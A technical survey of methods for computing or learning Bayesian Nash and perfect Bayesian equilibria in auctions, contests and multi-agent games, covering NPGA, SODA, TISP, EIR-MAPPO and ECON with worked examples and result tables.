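Each bidder bids half its valuation. For example, a bidder with a valuation of 0.8 bids 0.4, wins with probability 0.8 and has an expected utility of 0.32. If it bid 0.3, it would win with probability 0.6 and expect 0.30. If it bid 0.5, it would always win and again get 0.30.

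With n bidders, the bidder wins only if all n − 1 rivals have valuations below z, which has probability zⁿ⁻¹. The same steps then give

β(v) = (n − 1)v/n,

so bidders offer two thirds of their valuations when there are three of them and nine tenths when there are ten.

The prior affects this calculation through the probability of winning. If higher valuations were more common, so that a rival's valuation was below z with probability z² instead of z, each of the two bidders would bid two thirds of their valuation.

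### Neural Pseudogradient Ascent

*Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues, 2021) represents each bidder's strategy by a neural network that maps the bidder's valuation to a bid. All the bidders train at once, and each needs only its own valuation to bid.

Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the result. It fails in auctions because payoffs jump when the winner changes. Suppose a bidder with a valuation of 0.8 faces a rival bid of 0.4. If it bids below 0.4, it gets nothing, and bidding slightly more makes no difference, so the slope of its payoff is zero. If it bids above 0.4, it wins, but any increase in its bid reduces its payoff by the same amount, so the slope is −1. Backpropagation can therefore only push bids down. When Heidekrüger and colleagues tried it, all the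 bidders ended up bidding zero at every valuation.

Averaging over the rival's valuations removes the jump. Against a rival that bids half its valuation, a bid of b (up to 1/2) earns 2b(v − b) on average, which is smooth in b and peaks at v/2. The paper's method, Neural Pseudogradient Ascent (NPGA), estimates the slope of this average by experiment.

1. For each bidder, make 64 copies of its network and add random noise εₚ, with standard deviation σ, to the parameters of copy p.
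2. Calculate each copy's average utility φₚ over a large sample of valuations (about 262,000 draws in most experiments), while the other bidders keep their current networks.
3. Combine the results into the estimate g = (1/64σ²) Σₚ φₚεₚ.
4. Move the bidder's parameters a small distance in the direction g.

A copy with a high average utility has more influence on g, so the parameters move towards the changes that gave higher utility. If bids are too low, copies that bid slightly more win more auctions and earn more on average, even though they pay more whenever they win. The method only needs to run the auction and doesn't need a formula for the payoffs.

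The experiments covered 21 settings, 18 of which have a known equilibrium. The networks had two hidden layers of ten nodes and started from truthful bidding. The table gives results for single-item first-price auctions. The distance is the root-mean-square difference between the learned and equilibrium bids. The utility loss is how much utility a bidder loses by playing its learned strategy against rivals that play the equilibrium.

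| Valuations | Bidders | Distance | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 2 | 0.007 | under 0.0001 |
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 5 | 0.019 | 0.0001 |
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 10 | 0.030 | 0.0001 |
| Normal, mean 15, standard deviation 10 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.008 |
| Normal, mean 15, standard deviation 10 | 10 | 1.88 | 0.017 |

With ten bidders and uniform valuations, each bidder's expected utility at equilibrium is about 0.09, so a loss of 0.0001 amounts to roughly 0.1 per cent. The bottom row is less reassuring because the bids are off by almost 2, even though the average loss is close to zero. Heidekrüger and colleagues explain that a bidder with a low valuation and nine rivals almost never wins, so its bids barely affect its utility and training gives it little to learn from. They also estimated that the largest gain available at any single valuation in that setting was about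 2.2, compared with an average of 0.012. They consider the estimate of 2.2 pessimistic, but a method that maximises an average over types can be expected to produce a gap of this kind.

NPGA was designed mainly for combinatorial auctions, in which bidders bid on bundles of items. In the standard small example, two local bidders each want one of two items, and a global bidder wants both. The local bidders win only if their bids together beat the global bid, so each would like the other to contribute more. Under three payment rules with known equilibria, the utility loss was at most 0.0003 and the distance at most 0.05, for both independent and correlated valuations.

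Nobody has found the exact equilibrium for the version of this example in which winners pay their own bids. For that case, Heidekrüger and colleagues estimated the deviation gain by trying about a thousand alternative bids at each sampled valuation. The estimated gain was 0.0009 for a local bidder and 0.0016 for the global bidder, less than 1 per cent of their utilities.

The largest auction had four local and two global bidders. Each local bidder wanted two partly overlapping bundles of two items, and each global bidder wanted two partly overlapping bundles of four. With first-price payments, the estimated deviation gains were 0.0015 and 0.0010, again below 1 per cent of the bidders' utilities. NPGA took 81 minutes on one graphics card, while an earlier method by Bosshard and colleagues, which computes best replies valuation by valuation, took more than 54,000 processor-core hours for the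 same auction. But the earlier method was more accurate on the stricter test, where its estimated largest gain for any single valuation was 0.0037, compared with 0.0109 for NPGA.

### SODA

NPGA offers little assurance that the strategies it finds are an equilibrium, and checking them takes far more computation than a training step. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner, 2023) presents Simultaneous Online Dual Averaging (SODA), a method that avoids neural networks to get a firmer guarantee.

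SODA first replaces the continuous ranges of valuations and bids with grids, usually of 64 points each. A strategy is then a table of probabilities. The entry sₖₗ is the probability that the bidder draws valuation k and makes bid l, so each row must add up to the prior probability of its valuation. Given the other bidders' current tables, one can calculate the expected payoff cₖₗ of making bid l at valuation k. The bidder's expected utility is

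Σₖₗ sₖₗ cₖₗ,

which is linear in its own table. The gradient is simply the table of payoffs c, so there is no jump to work around.

Dual averaging keeps a running total of these payoffs for each bid at each valuation, multiplied by a step size that shrinks over time. In the most common version, the bidder makes each bid with a probability proportional to the exponential of that bid's total. Suppose a bidder with a valuation of 0.9 can bid 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, it and its rival both start with equal probabilities, and nobody wins a tie. Bidding 0.2 never wins, bidding 0.4 wins a third of the time and earns 0.167 on average, and bidding 0.6 wins two thirds of the time and earns 0.2. With a step size of 5, the probabilities change from a third each to 0.17, 0.38 and 0.45. The rival updates its probabilities at the same time, which changes the payoffs, and the process repeats.

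If the tables converge, they must converge to an equilibrium of the discretised auction. Suppose that in the limit a bidder used a bid that earned less, by some amount g, than another bid at the same valuation. Once the tables were close to their limit, the better bid's running total would grow faster than the worse one's, by at least g/2 times the step size in every round. The step sizes shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so the gap between the totals would grow without bound and the worse bid's probability would fall to zero. This contradicts the assumption that the bidder used it in the limit. So every bid used in the limit is a best reply at its valuation, which is the equilibrium condition.

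The argument doesn't show that the tables will settle, and no finite run can prove that they have. But the deviation gain is easy to compute on the grid, since the best reply is the bid with the highest payoff at each valuation. Bichler and colleagues stopped a run when no bidder could improve its utility on the grid by more than 0.01 per cent. They also proved that, in single-item auctions, moving from the grid back to continuous valuations and bids increases ε by at most an amount proportional to the grid spacing.

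Their experiments included auctions in which a bidder can infer something about the others from its own observation. In the common-value auction in the table, the item is worth the same to all three bidders, but each has only a noisy estimate of that value. In the second auction, the two bidders' estimates are correlated. The third is the two-item auction with local and global bidders. It uses one of the payment rules with a known equilibrium, and the local valuations have a correlation of 0.5. Losses are percentages of equilibrium utility, and the ranges cover two versions of SODA.

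| Auction | Method | Distance | Utility loss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common value, second-price, 3 bidders | SODA | 0.019–0.034 | 0.3–0.7% | 10–16 minutes |
| | NPGA | 0.009 | under 0.1% | 15 minutes |
| Correlated estimates, first-price, 2 bidders | SODA | 0.012–0.014 | 0.2% | 11–16 seconds |
| | NPGA | 0.018 | 0.2% | 15 minutes |
| Two items, 3 bidders | SODA | 0.022–0.024 | 0.1% | 1–34 seconds |
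| | NPGA | 0.011 | under 0.1% | 15 minutes |

SODA ran on a laptop and was often much faster, with similar accuracy. The distances partly reflect the grid, because a bidder can choose from only 64 bids. Other update rules gave similar results on most of these auctions, which suggests that SODA's success does not depend specifically on dual averaging. Bichler and colleagues report solving auctions with dozens of bidders in seconds when valuations are independent.

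The method's weakness is the size of its tables. On 64-point grids, one valuation and one bid require 4,096 entries, but two of each require almost 17 million. A neural network doesn't grow in this way, so NPGA remains useful when bidders want several bundles.

### Auctions and contests with several stages

NPGA and SODA were designed for games with a single decision. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler, 2023) uses standard reinforcement learning for games in which players act several times and receive new information between actions.

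The two algorithms compared are REINFORCE and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). REINFORCE plays many games and makes each action more or less likely according to the utility that followed it. PPO adds a second network, which estimates the value of the current situation, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. In both, the policy network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, from which the player draws its bid. Because the bids are random, a small change in the mean changes the probability of winning only slightly, so jumps in the payoff no longer prevent ordinary backpropagation.

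The first test was a sequential auction, in which identical items are sold one at a time to bidders who each want only one. With N bidders, T items and uniform valuations, the first-price equilibrium bid in stage t is

β(v) = (N − T)v/(N − t + 1).

For three bidders and two items, this means bidding a third of one's valuation in the first stage and half in the second. Bidders bid less at first because they will have another chance to win. The two bidders who remain in the second stage follow the two-bidder rule derived above.

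The second test is a contest between four players whose valuations for a prize are drawn uniformly between 1 and 1.5. The players compete in pairs, and everyone pays their bid whether they win or lose. The two winners then meet in a final, where each player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Before the final, each finalist learns the other's first-round bid, so a player may bid high in that round to look strong. In the third test, one firm sets a price, and a second firm sees it before setting its own. Each firm's costs are private.

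The table gives PPO's results, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | Players | Distance | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, 1 item | 2 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| First-price auction, 2 items in sequence | 3 | 0.005 | under 0.0001 |
| First-price auction, 4 items in sequence | 5 | 0.006 | under 0.0001 |
| Second-price auction, 4 items in sequence | 5 | 0.007 | under 0.0001 |
| Elimination contest | 4 | 0.003 in round 1, 0.001 in the final | under 0.0001 |
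| Price competition, first firm | 2 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| Price competition, second firm | 2 | 0.006 | 0.044 |

REINFORCE was usually somewhat less accurate, with distances of up to 0.014 in the sequential auctions, but its losses there were also tiny. The second firm's loss is the largest in the table, at close to 2 per cent of its expected equilibrium utility of about 2.27.

In most of these runs, bidders in the same position shared one network, which forced them to use the same strategy. Pieroth and colleagues then gave each of three bidders its own network in a second-price auction of two items. The bidders consistently learned an asymmetric solution in which two of them bid more in the first stage than in the usual equilibrium and the third bid less. Each bidder's estimated gain from deviating was below 0.001, and all three earned nearly the same. The researchers could not find this equilibrium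 in the literature. A shared prior therefore doesn't guarantee a unique outcome, and in such a game the strategies of bidders from different training runs might not form an equilibrium when combined.

These experiments count against Li and colleagues' strong claim that agents cannot reach equilibrium without access to each other's utilities or a model of them. NPGA and REINFORCE update a bidder's network using only its own payoffs, and neither has a critic that receives the rivals' valuations. The prior affects the result through the sampler, which draws the simulated rivals' valuations. Simulated rivals drawn from the right distribution are arguably a model of the others, but this model describes a population, and building it doesn't require any real competitor to disclose its valuation.

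### Games without known solutions

Most auctions have no known equilibrium, and a learning method is more useful if it also works for those auctions. Pieroth and colleagues made their three games mathematically intractable by introducing risk aversion, correlated information or different priors across players. To estimate the deviation gain, they searched over strategies that treat similar information alike, using a grid of 64 points and about two million simulated games.

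In the sequential auctions with risk-averse bidders and correlated information, the estimated gains were all below 0.002. They ranged from 0.003 to 0.008 when the elimination contest paired weak players with strong ones. The weak players learned to bid nothing in the first round if their valuations were low, and to bid more aggressively than the strong players if their valuations were high. The largest estimated gains in the contests were 0.017 with PPO and 0.033 with REINFORCE, when players had correlated estimates of the prize's value and saw each other's estimates before the final.

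Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true deviation gain. A negative estimate means the learned strategy did better than every strategy in the search. In one version of the price competition, the estimate for the second firm was about −0.09, so the search was too coarse to show whether that firm could gain by deviating.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to make these methods faster and use them inside larger problems. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) state in *Learning Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Auction Games via Approximate Best Response* that the convergence rate of existing methods in a classic symmetric auction depends on the square of the number of bidders. Their method uses an analytic formula for the gradient and minimises an upper bound on the distance from equilibrium. They prove that, near the equilibrium, its convergence rate does not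 depend on the number of bidders.

*Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025) tests whether conditioning on types helps when learning about the game itself. One model predicted a player's payoff given that player's type, and another predicted the average payoff over all types. In a simulated auction of search advertisements, using the model with the type as an input approximated the equilibrium more reliably. This model could also compute better replies for particular types without new data.

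*First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (Ho, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains the auction as well as the bidders. Every change to the rules changes the equilibrium, so the algorithm recomputes the bidders' strategies after each small change, starting from the previous ones. With two bidders and one item, the resulting auctions raised 0.404 and 0.435 in two settings where the theoretical maximum revenues were 0.417 and 0.453, respectively. With two items, revenue was 0.842, compared with 0.878 for a trained auction in which truthful bidding is optimal. Revenue is only indirect evidence about equilibrium, but these figures would be hard to interpret if the bidders' strategies were far from it.

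*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared nine algorithms on small takeover auctions with two bidders. In an auction with five possible values and six bid levels, PPO and a close variant had the lowest average deviation gains of the learning methods, at 0.016 and 0.013. Two older deep-learning methods for games with hidden information had gains of 0.12 and 0.50. A standard exact algorithm reached 0.004 in 69 seconds, while PPO took about 300 seconds. The learning methods were worth using only when the game was too large to write out in full, and for games that large Naboulsi could obtain only a lower bound on the deviation gain.

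This comparison scores each bidder by its profit minus its rival's, so that standard tools for zero-sum games apply. Naboulsi acknowledges that this gives bidders a reason to reduce each other's profit and so changes the equilibrium. In the first-price auction with two uniform valuations, the same scoring would raise the equilibrium bid from half the valuation to two thirds. The rankings are therefore evidence about a related game rather than the original auction. For economic questions, such as how much information a bidder should buy, Naboulsi computed the original auction's equilibrium separately.

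### Small games, known rules and a given prior

The games described here with individually modelled strategic bidders have at most a few dozen players, and those with several stages have at most five. Each player usually makes one to four decisions, each consisting of one or two numbers, but tasks for robots or vehicles can involve hundreds of decisions. Computing the outcome of an auction can also be slow. In the six-bidder combinatorial auction, replacing first-price payments with a more complicated payment rule increased the time per NPGA step from 1 second to 275 seconds, even with smaller samples.

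Checking whether strategies form an equilibrium also becomes harder as the number of stages grows. Pieroth and colleagues' search for better strategies took about two minutes for a two-stage game and five hours for a four-stage one, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) handles large numbers of bidders by treating rivals as a continuous population instead of modelling each one, but this is only an approximation when the number of bidders is finite.

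All of these methods assume that the designer can simulate the game under its exact rules and draw types from the correct prior. In an auction, the rules are public and past bids may offer some evidence about valuations. When the agents belong to competing firms with several objectives, the designer may have neither known rules nor such evidence. If the designer draws types from the wrong distribution, the policies will be best replies to a population that differs from the real one.

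There is less evidence outside auctions. *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (2025) also uses a common prior and policies that take the state and the agent's own type as inputs, in games that move through a series of states. However, its agents report their types to a central mechanism that recommends actions, so it doesn't test decentralised execution.

In games with several stages, strategies with a low average deviation gain can also differ from the theoretical equilibrium. In November 2026, *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* reported on 150 sets of learned strategies for auctions in which bidders repeatedly decide whether to stay in. All 150 passed the test for a small deviation gain, but only 141 matched the theoretical equilibrium. The other nine all came from auctions with four bidders and no reimbursement of their costs. The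 mismatch arises partly because some sequences of events are so rare that responding badly to them barely lowers a bidder's average payoff. Pieroth and colleagues likewise looked only for Nash equilibria, which do not restrict how a player acts after events that have probability zero in equilibrium.

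## The view that agents must update their beliefs while they act

A prior describes what agents know when they first meet. If they interact over many steps, they learn more from each action they observe. For example, a car that has shared a road with the same van for an hour should no longer treat the van as a random draw from the population. An agent that knows others are watching may also choose actions partly for what they reveal. On this view, agents must revise their beliefs about each other as they act, and their policies must be optimal after every sequence of events, not only on average at the start.

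### What one observed choice reveals

Suppose a delivery van makes two trips on the two roads, keeping the same weights, and meets a different car each time. The van is equally likely to be eager, with a weight of 0.9 on speed and 0.1 on safety, or cautious, with 0.58 on speed and 0.42 on safety. The cars' weights are uniform, as before. The cars expect an eager van to take the fast road 90 per cent of the time and a cautious van to take it 30 per cent.

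The second car knows which road the van took on the first trip. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each type by the probability that this type would have acted as observed, and rescales the results to add up to one. If the van took the fast road, the second car's belief that it is eager is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

If the van takes the safe road, the belief falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125. The size of the change depends on how differently the two types behave. If cautious vans took the fast road 80 per cent of the time, seeing a van there would raise the belief only from 0.5 to 0.53.

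The second car's belief affects which road it takes. After a fast first trip, it expects the van on the fast road with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, and after a safe one with probability 0.375. By the threshold rule 1/(2 − p), it then takes the fast road itself if its weight on speed is at least 0.8 in the first case or 0.615 in the second. So the van meets the second car on the fast road 20 per cent of the time after a fast first trip and 38 per cent of the time after a safe one.

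This gives a cautious van a reason to act like an eager one. On the first trip, the fast road is worth 0.414 to it and the safe road 0.42, so a van that ignored the future would take the safe road. It would do the same on the second trip, for a total of 0.84. If it takes the fast road both times, it gets 0.006 less on the first trip but 0.464 on the second, for a total of 0.878.

Cars that understood this would expect cautious vans to take the fast road more than 30 per cent of the time, so they would learn less from a fast first trip. Because the cars' correct beliefs depend on the van's policy, and the van's best policy depends on those beliefs, one has to solve for both together.

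### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

The standard solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of a policy for every agent and a belief for every history, meaning every sequence of events an agent might have observed. It has to meet two conditions:

- After every history, each agent's policy from then on maximises its expected utility, given its belief and the other agents' policies.
- Beliefs follow from the policies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

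Bayes' rule does not apply after an event that had probability zero, because it would require dividing zero by zero. The weakest definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows any belief in that case, and stricter definitions add restrictions.

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium only has to be optimal when play begins, so it can rest on threats that nobody would carry out. For example, a firm might deter a rival by threatening a price war that would ruin them both. If the rival believes the threat, the firm never has to act on it, so planning a ruinous price war does not lower the firm's payoff. *Temporal Induced Self-Play for Stochastic Bayesian Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes Nash from perfect Bayesian equilibria with two measures of error. The error of an approximate Nash equilibrium is the largest gain from deviating after any history that can occur under the current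 policies. The error of an approximate perfect Bayesian equilibrium is the largest such gain after any history at all.

One objection is that agents trained against a fixed prior already update their beliefs if their policies take the whole history as input. A policy that maximises the average over histories responds well to each history that can occur, just as one that maximises the average over types does well for each type. An exact Bayesian Nash equilibrium with full memory is therefore optimal against updated beliefs after every history of positive probability, even if the network never calculates a belief.

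This objection holds only for exact equilibria. Trained policies can respond poorly to rare histories, as in some of the multi-stage auctions, and most histories in a long game are rare. Two players with two actions each can produce more than a million histories in ten rounds, whereas a belief about two types is a single number.

### Partners with unknown types

Beliefs of this kind entered multi-agent learning through ad hoc coordination, the problem of working with partners an agent has never met. In 2013, Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy modelled this problem as a stochastic Bayesian game, in which play moves through a series of states and each player has a hidden type, and introduced an algorithm called Harsanyi-Bellman ad hoc coordination. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, list the research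 that followed on partners with varying types, teams with changing membership and coordination with people.

In this type-based method, the agent starts with a list of types its partner might have, each a complete rule for behaviour. After each action it observes, it updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule, then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run utility, averaged over the types. With the probabilities above, a van that took the fast road twice would be eager with probability 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09) = 0.9.

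The result is a best reply but not necessarily an equilibrium. The method fixes the partner's behaviour for each type, so it does not test whether a cautious partner would gain by imitating an eager one. It also depends on the list containing a type close to the partner's true one.

### Temporal Induced Self-Play

Chen and colleagues let both sides adapt. In most of their experiments, player 1 has a private type that affects the payoffs, and player 2 must infer it. Both players observe all actions and the state, but learn their payoffs only at the end so that the payoffs don't reveal the type. Player 2's policy takes the state and player 2's current belief as inputs. Player 1 can calculate this belief, so its policy takes the same inputs plus its own type.

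Ordinary self-play starts every game at the beginning, so it rarely visits unusual situations. Temporal Induced Self-Play (TISP) trains in the opposite order.

1. Choose a set of beliefs spread over all the possible ones.
2. Start with the last round. For each chosen belief, draw random states, draw player 1's type according to that belief, and train both players on this single round.
3. Record the value of the round to each player for each state and belief.
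4. Go back one round and train again, adding the recorded value of the next round to each payoff.
5. Continue to the first round.

TISP splits a ten-round game into ten sets of one-round games and trains the players at chosen beliefs that normal play might never produce. It uses separate networks for each chosen belief because a small change in belief can require a completely different action, and Chen and colleagues found that a single network often failed to learn these abrupt changes. For a belief between the chosen ones, TISP averages the policies of all the chosen beliefs, giving the most weight to the nearest.

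For zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, Chen and colleagues prove that the result is an approximate perfect Bayesian equilibrium with an error of

ε = L(dU + c/√T).

Here L is the number of rounds, T is the number of training iterations, and c is a constant. The largest distance from any belief to the nearest chosen one is d, and U is L times the range of payoffs in one round. With ten rounds, payoffs between −1 and 1, and d = 0.01, the first term alone is 10 × 0.01 × 20 = 2, a tenth of the range of total payoffs. The guarantee is therefore loose unless the chosen beliefs are very close together.

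The main test was a ten-round security game in which an attacker of unknown type chooses one of two targets each round and a defender guards one. The table gives the error, measured as the largest gain from deviating after any history, averaged over five versions of the game.

| Method | Zero-sum, 2 types | General-sum, 2 types | Zero-sum, 3 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| TISP with policy gradients | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
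| Recurrent network that reads the history | 15.2 | 34.6 | 18.2 |
| Beliefs as input, ordinary self-play | 101.2 | 89.2 | 79.7 |
| Beliefs as input, backward training, no separate networks | 27.5 | 83.0 | 40.8 |

TISP performs much better, but the table doesn't show that beliefs are the reason. A network that received beliefs but was trained in the ordinary way did worse than the recurrent network, which received no beliefs. The improvement came from combining beliefs with backward training and separate networks. An exact method based on mathematical programming was much more accurate in short games, with errors of around 0.00001 at six rounds compared with 0.2 for TISP, but it ran out of memory at seven rounds.

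### When a player wants to reveal its type

TISP also accounts for signalling. When it adjusts player 1's policy, it includes the effect of the change on player 2's later beliefs. Chen and colleagues tested this in a game with two rounds. In the first round, player 1 chooses one of two actions and earns 1 if it chooses action 1. In the second, player 2 either guesses player 1's type, earning 10 if right and −20 if wrong, or declines and earns 0. Player 1 earns 5 if player 2 guesses, whether or not the guess is right. Player 2 should therefore guess only if it is more than two-thirds sure of player 1's type, so player 1 benefits from making player 2 that sure.

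With the extra effect, player 1 took action 1 with probability 0.985 as type 1 and 0.258 as type 2. Player 2 could then tell the types apart well enough to guess, and the two types earned 5.985 and 5.258 respectively. When Chen and colleagues removed the effect, both types nearly always took action 1, player 2 did not guess, and each type earned about 1. The researchers regard the informative policy as very close to the best perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

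This is inconsistent with the payoffs. After action 1, player 2 guesses type 1, and player 1 earns its 5 whether or not the guess is right. Type 2 could therefore earn 6 instead of 5.258 by always taking action 1. With equally likely types, the game does have an informative equilibrium, but in it type 1 always takes action 1, type 2 takes it half the time, and player 2 guesses with probability 0.8 after seeing action 1. Both types then earn 5.

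The error arises because the extra effect treats player 2 as knowing about every change in player 1's policy and reinterpreting player 1's actions accordingly. In the equilibrium condition, a deviation is secret, and player 2 keeps interpreting actions as before. TISP with this effect therefore searches for the best policy player 1 could announce in advance. In a zero-sum game, such a policy is also an equilibrium policy, which fits the scope of the proof. In other games it may not be, although the measured errors in the general-sum security games were small.

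### When a player wants to hide its type

In a third game, player 1 is an ally or an enemy with equal probability and moves across a grid towards a target in the upper left or upper right corner. Player 2 can tag player 1 as an enemy, gaining 10 if right and losing 20 if wrong, so player 2 should tag only if it is more than two-thirds sure. (An appendix to the paper lists payoffs of 20 and −10 instead, which would justify tagging from the start.) Player 1 loses 10 whenever player 2 tags it.

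At one starting position, the TISP policy moved an enemy up with probability 0.932 and an ally up with probability 0.839. Seeing one move up therefore raises the belief that the agent is an enemy only from 0.5 to 0.53. A policy trained on beliefs without the rest of TISP always moved enemies up and allies left, so a single move revealed the agent's type.

Chen and colleagues then trained a new player 2 to exploit each fixed policy. Enemies that used the TISP policy scored −2.4 on average, compared with −2.7 for the recurrent network and −9.3 for the policy that revealed the type at once. However, TISP was trained on 10 million samples, compared with about 2 million for the other two.

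TISP is hard to extend to private weight vectors because it has to cover so many beliefs. Spacing beliefs 0.01 apart requires 101 beliefs for two types, 5,151 for three and about 4.6 million for five, and weights between 0 and 1 allow infinitely many types. If both players have hidden types, TISP needs networks for every pair of beliefs.

To interpret an opponent's actions during execution, player 2 needs the opponent's policy, and it uses the one from its own training run. If the real opponent trained in a different run, player 2 may draw the wrong conclusions. If the opponent takes an action that had probability zero in training, TISP resets the belief to equal probabilities.

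### Compressing private histories

TISP replaces a long history with a belief. A single agent in a partly observable environment can act optimally using only its belief about the current state. Games are harder because the correct belief depends on the other players' policies. Agents may also have long private histories, which the others would have to form beliefs about.

Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2023), in *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions*, compress these histories in two stages. Each agent first reduces its private history to a summary that it can update from its latest action and observations. The summary must lead to the same beliefs about the state and the other agents' summaries as the full private history would. For example, a vehicle might keep its latest estimate of how icy a road is and discard the sensor readings used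 to make it.

Next, the agents replace the information they all share with beliefs about the state and everyone's summaries. Each agent has its own belief, which all the other agents can also calculate. A policy then depends only on the agent's private summary and these shared beliefs. Ouyang and colleagues work backwards from the last step, as TISP does, and find a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if every step has a solution. Their method doesn't require agents to see each other's actions, so it fits decentralised execution better than TISP does.

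However, some steps may have no solution. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) compares kinds of compression in games with finitely many steps, states and actions.

| What each player keeps | Does an equilibrium in such policies always exist? | Does it preserve every equilibrium payoff? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually sufficient information: enough for a best reply if the others also use their summaries | Yes | Not guaranteed |
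| Unilaterally sufficient information: enough whatever the others do | Yes | Yes for Bayesian Nash equilibria, but not for every form of perfect Bayesian equilibrium |
| A private summary and a shared belief that depends on the players' policies | No | No |

The summaries in the top two rows, which might be the latest observation or a count of past actions, do not depend on the policies. The bottom row describes the belief-based approach. Tang and colleagues give a counterexample to an earlier paper's conjecture that equilibria of this kind always exist.

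An equilibrium can require players to act differently after two histories that lead to the same belief, for example to keep another player indifferent between two earlier actions. A policy that receives only the belief cannot do this. TISP's policies also replace the history with a belief, so outside zero-sum games there may be no equilibrium among such policies, even if one exists among policies that use the full history.

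Teams with a single common reward avoid the problem. Garrido-Merchán describes an exact reduction of such a team to one decision-maker, whose state summarises everything the agents might have experienced. But updating this summary requires a full model of the environment, so the reduction is more useful for planning than for learning.

### A teammate that may have turned adversarial

Li, Guo and colleagues apply belief updating to robot teams in which one member may malfunction or come under an attacker's control. Each agent's hidden type is either cooperative or adversarial. Cooperative agents share one reward, which an adversary tries to minimise. This is an extreme form of private utility, because the only possible utility functions are the shared reward and its negative.

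In the simplest test game, two agents play 100 rounds. In one state they succeed by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different actions. An agent should follow a predictable pattern with an ally but randomise evenly against an adversary. Randomising evenly succeeds half the time whatever the adversary does. An agent that must use one policy for both cases will do badly in at least one of them.

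Li, Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish two equilibrium concepts. Write θ for the types of all the agents, H for an agent's history and V(θ) for the team's expected total reward when any adversary does its worst. In an ex ante equilibrium, the cooperative agents maximise

Σ p(θ) V(θ),

which uses the prior throughout. In an ex interim equilibrium, they maximise

Σ p(θ | H) V(θ),

which uses the updated belief after each history. Game theorists usually reserve "interim" for the point at which a player knows its own type, but here it refers to everything the agent has seen so far. This concept is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium with a worst-case adversary.

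The paper proves that, in the long run, ex interim policies do at least as well as ex ante ones against such an adversary, because agents' beliefs converge to the truth. This argument holds only if the adversary behaves recognisably. Agents cannot use Bayes' rule to identify an adversary that imitates an ally perfectly, although it also does no damage while imitating one.

### A fast adversary and a slow team

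The algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, adds beliefs and an adversary to a multi-agent version of PPO.

1. Draw the types. In training, there is no adversary half the time, and otherwise one agent chosen at random is the adversary.
2. At each step, every agent's belief network estimates the types from that agent's own history. The policy takes this belief as an input.
3. If an agent is adversarial, the adversary's policy chooses its action instead.
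4. The critic learns to estimate the team's future reward from the state, the actions and the belief.
5. The belief network learns from the true types, which the simulator knows.
6. The adversary's policy changes to lower the team's reward, and the cooperative policy changes to raise it.

Exact Bayesian updating requires the other agents' policies, which an agent doesn't have at execution. The belief network instead learns from examples to approximate the update.

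The adversary's policy learns faster than the team's, which is why Li, Guo and colleagues call the method a two-timescale actor-critic. The adversary has nearly reached its best reply before the team changes much, so the team learns against something close to the worst case. Giving the adversary a higher learning rate made training unstable in some games, so in practice the adversary updates five or ten times for each team update.

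Li, Guo and colleagues prove that this process converges to an ex interim equilibrium with probability one, but only under strong conditions. The learning process must visit every combination of state, action and type infinitely often. The proof also assumes that some equilibrium attracts the learning process from any starting point, which is much of what one would want to prove.

The experiments used the matching game, a food-gathering task and a small StarCraft battle. The researchers froze each team's policy and trained a new adversary that controlled each agent in turn. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three games. It performed as well as a version that received the true types, so its imperfect beliefs did little harm. Averaged over a wider set of threats, including random teammates and corrupted observations, it beat the other methods by about 6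 per cent in the first two games and 25 per cent in StarCraft.

One of those other methods was the same algorithm without beliefs, which aimed at the ex ante equilibrium. In StarCraft, its agents spread their fire over two enemies, while EIR-MAPPO's agents concentrated theirs. This comparison supports using beliefs, but it may exaggerate their importance because, according to the paper's settings, the belief network had recurrent memory and the policy networks did not. Some of the advantage could therefore come from remembering earlier steps, which a recurrent policy could do without explicit beliefs.

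The belief network has few possibilities to distinguish because there are only two types and at most one adversary. There would be many more if the types were weight vectors, and small differences in weights may hardly show in behaviour.

### Language models that exchange fewer messages

ECON, the method in *From Debate to Equilibrium*, applies beliefs to groups of language models that answer questions together. In multi-agent debate, the more common approach, the models read and criticise each other's answers over several rounds, which uses a lot of text. In ECON, a coordinating model sends a short strategy to three other models, which answer independently, and then combines their answers.

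Each answering model has a small belief network that turns the model's history into a list of numbers called a belief state. The belief state controls how random the model's wording is and how strongly it avoids repetition. The language models themselves don't change. During training, a shared network combines all the belief states and adjusts the belief networks to improve the group's answer.

The same reward formula applies to all the agents, so they do not have differing private utilities. The formula combines agreement with the final answer, performance on the task and contribution to the group. Each agent doesn't know the others' histories and strategies. Its belief state is whatever internal summary helps the network predict reward. This summary is not a probability distribution over types, and the method does not update it by Bayes' rule.

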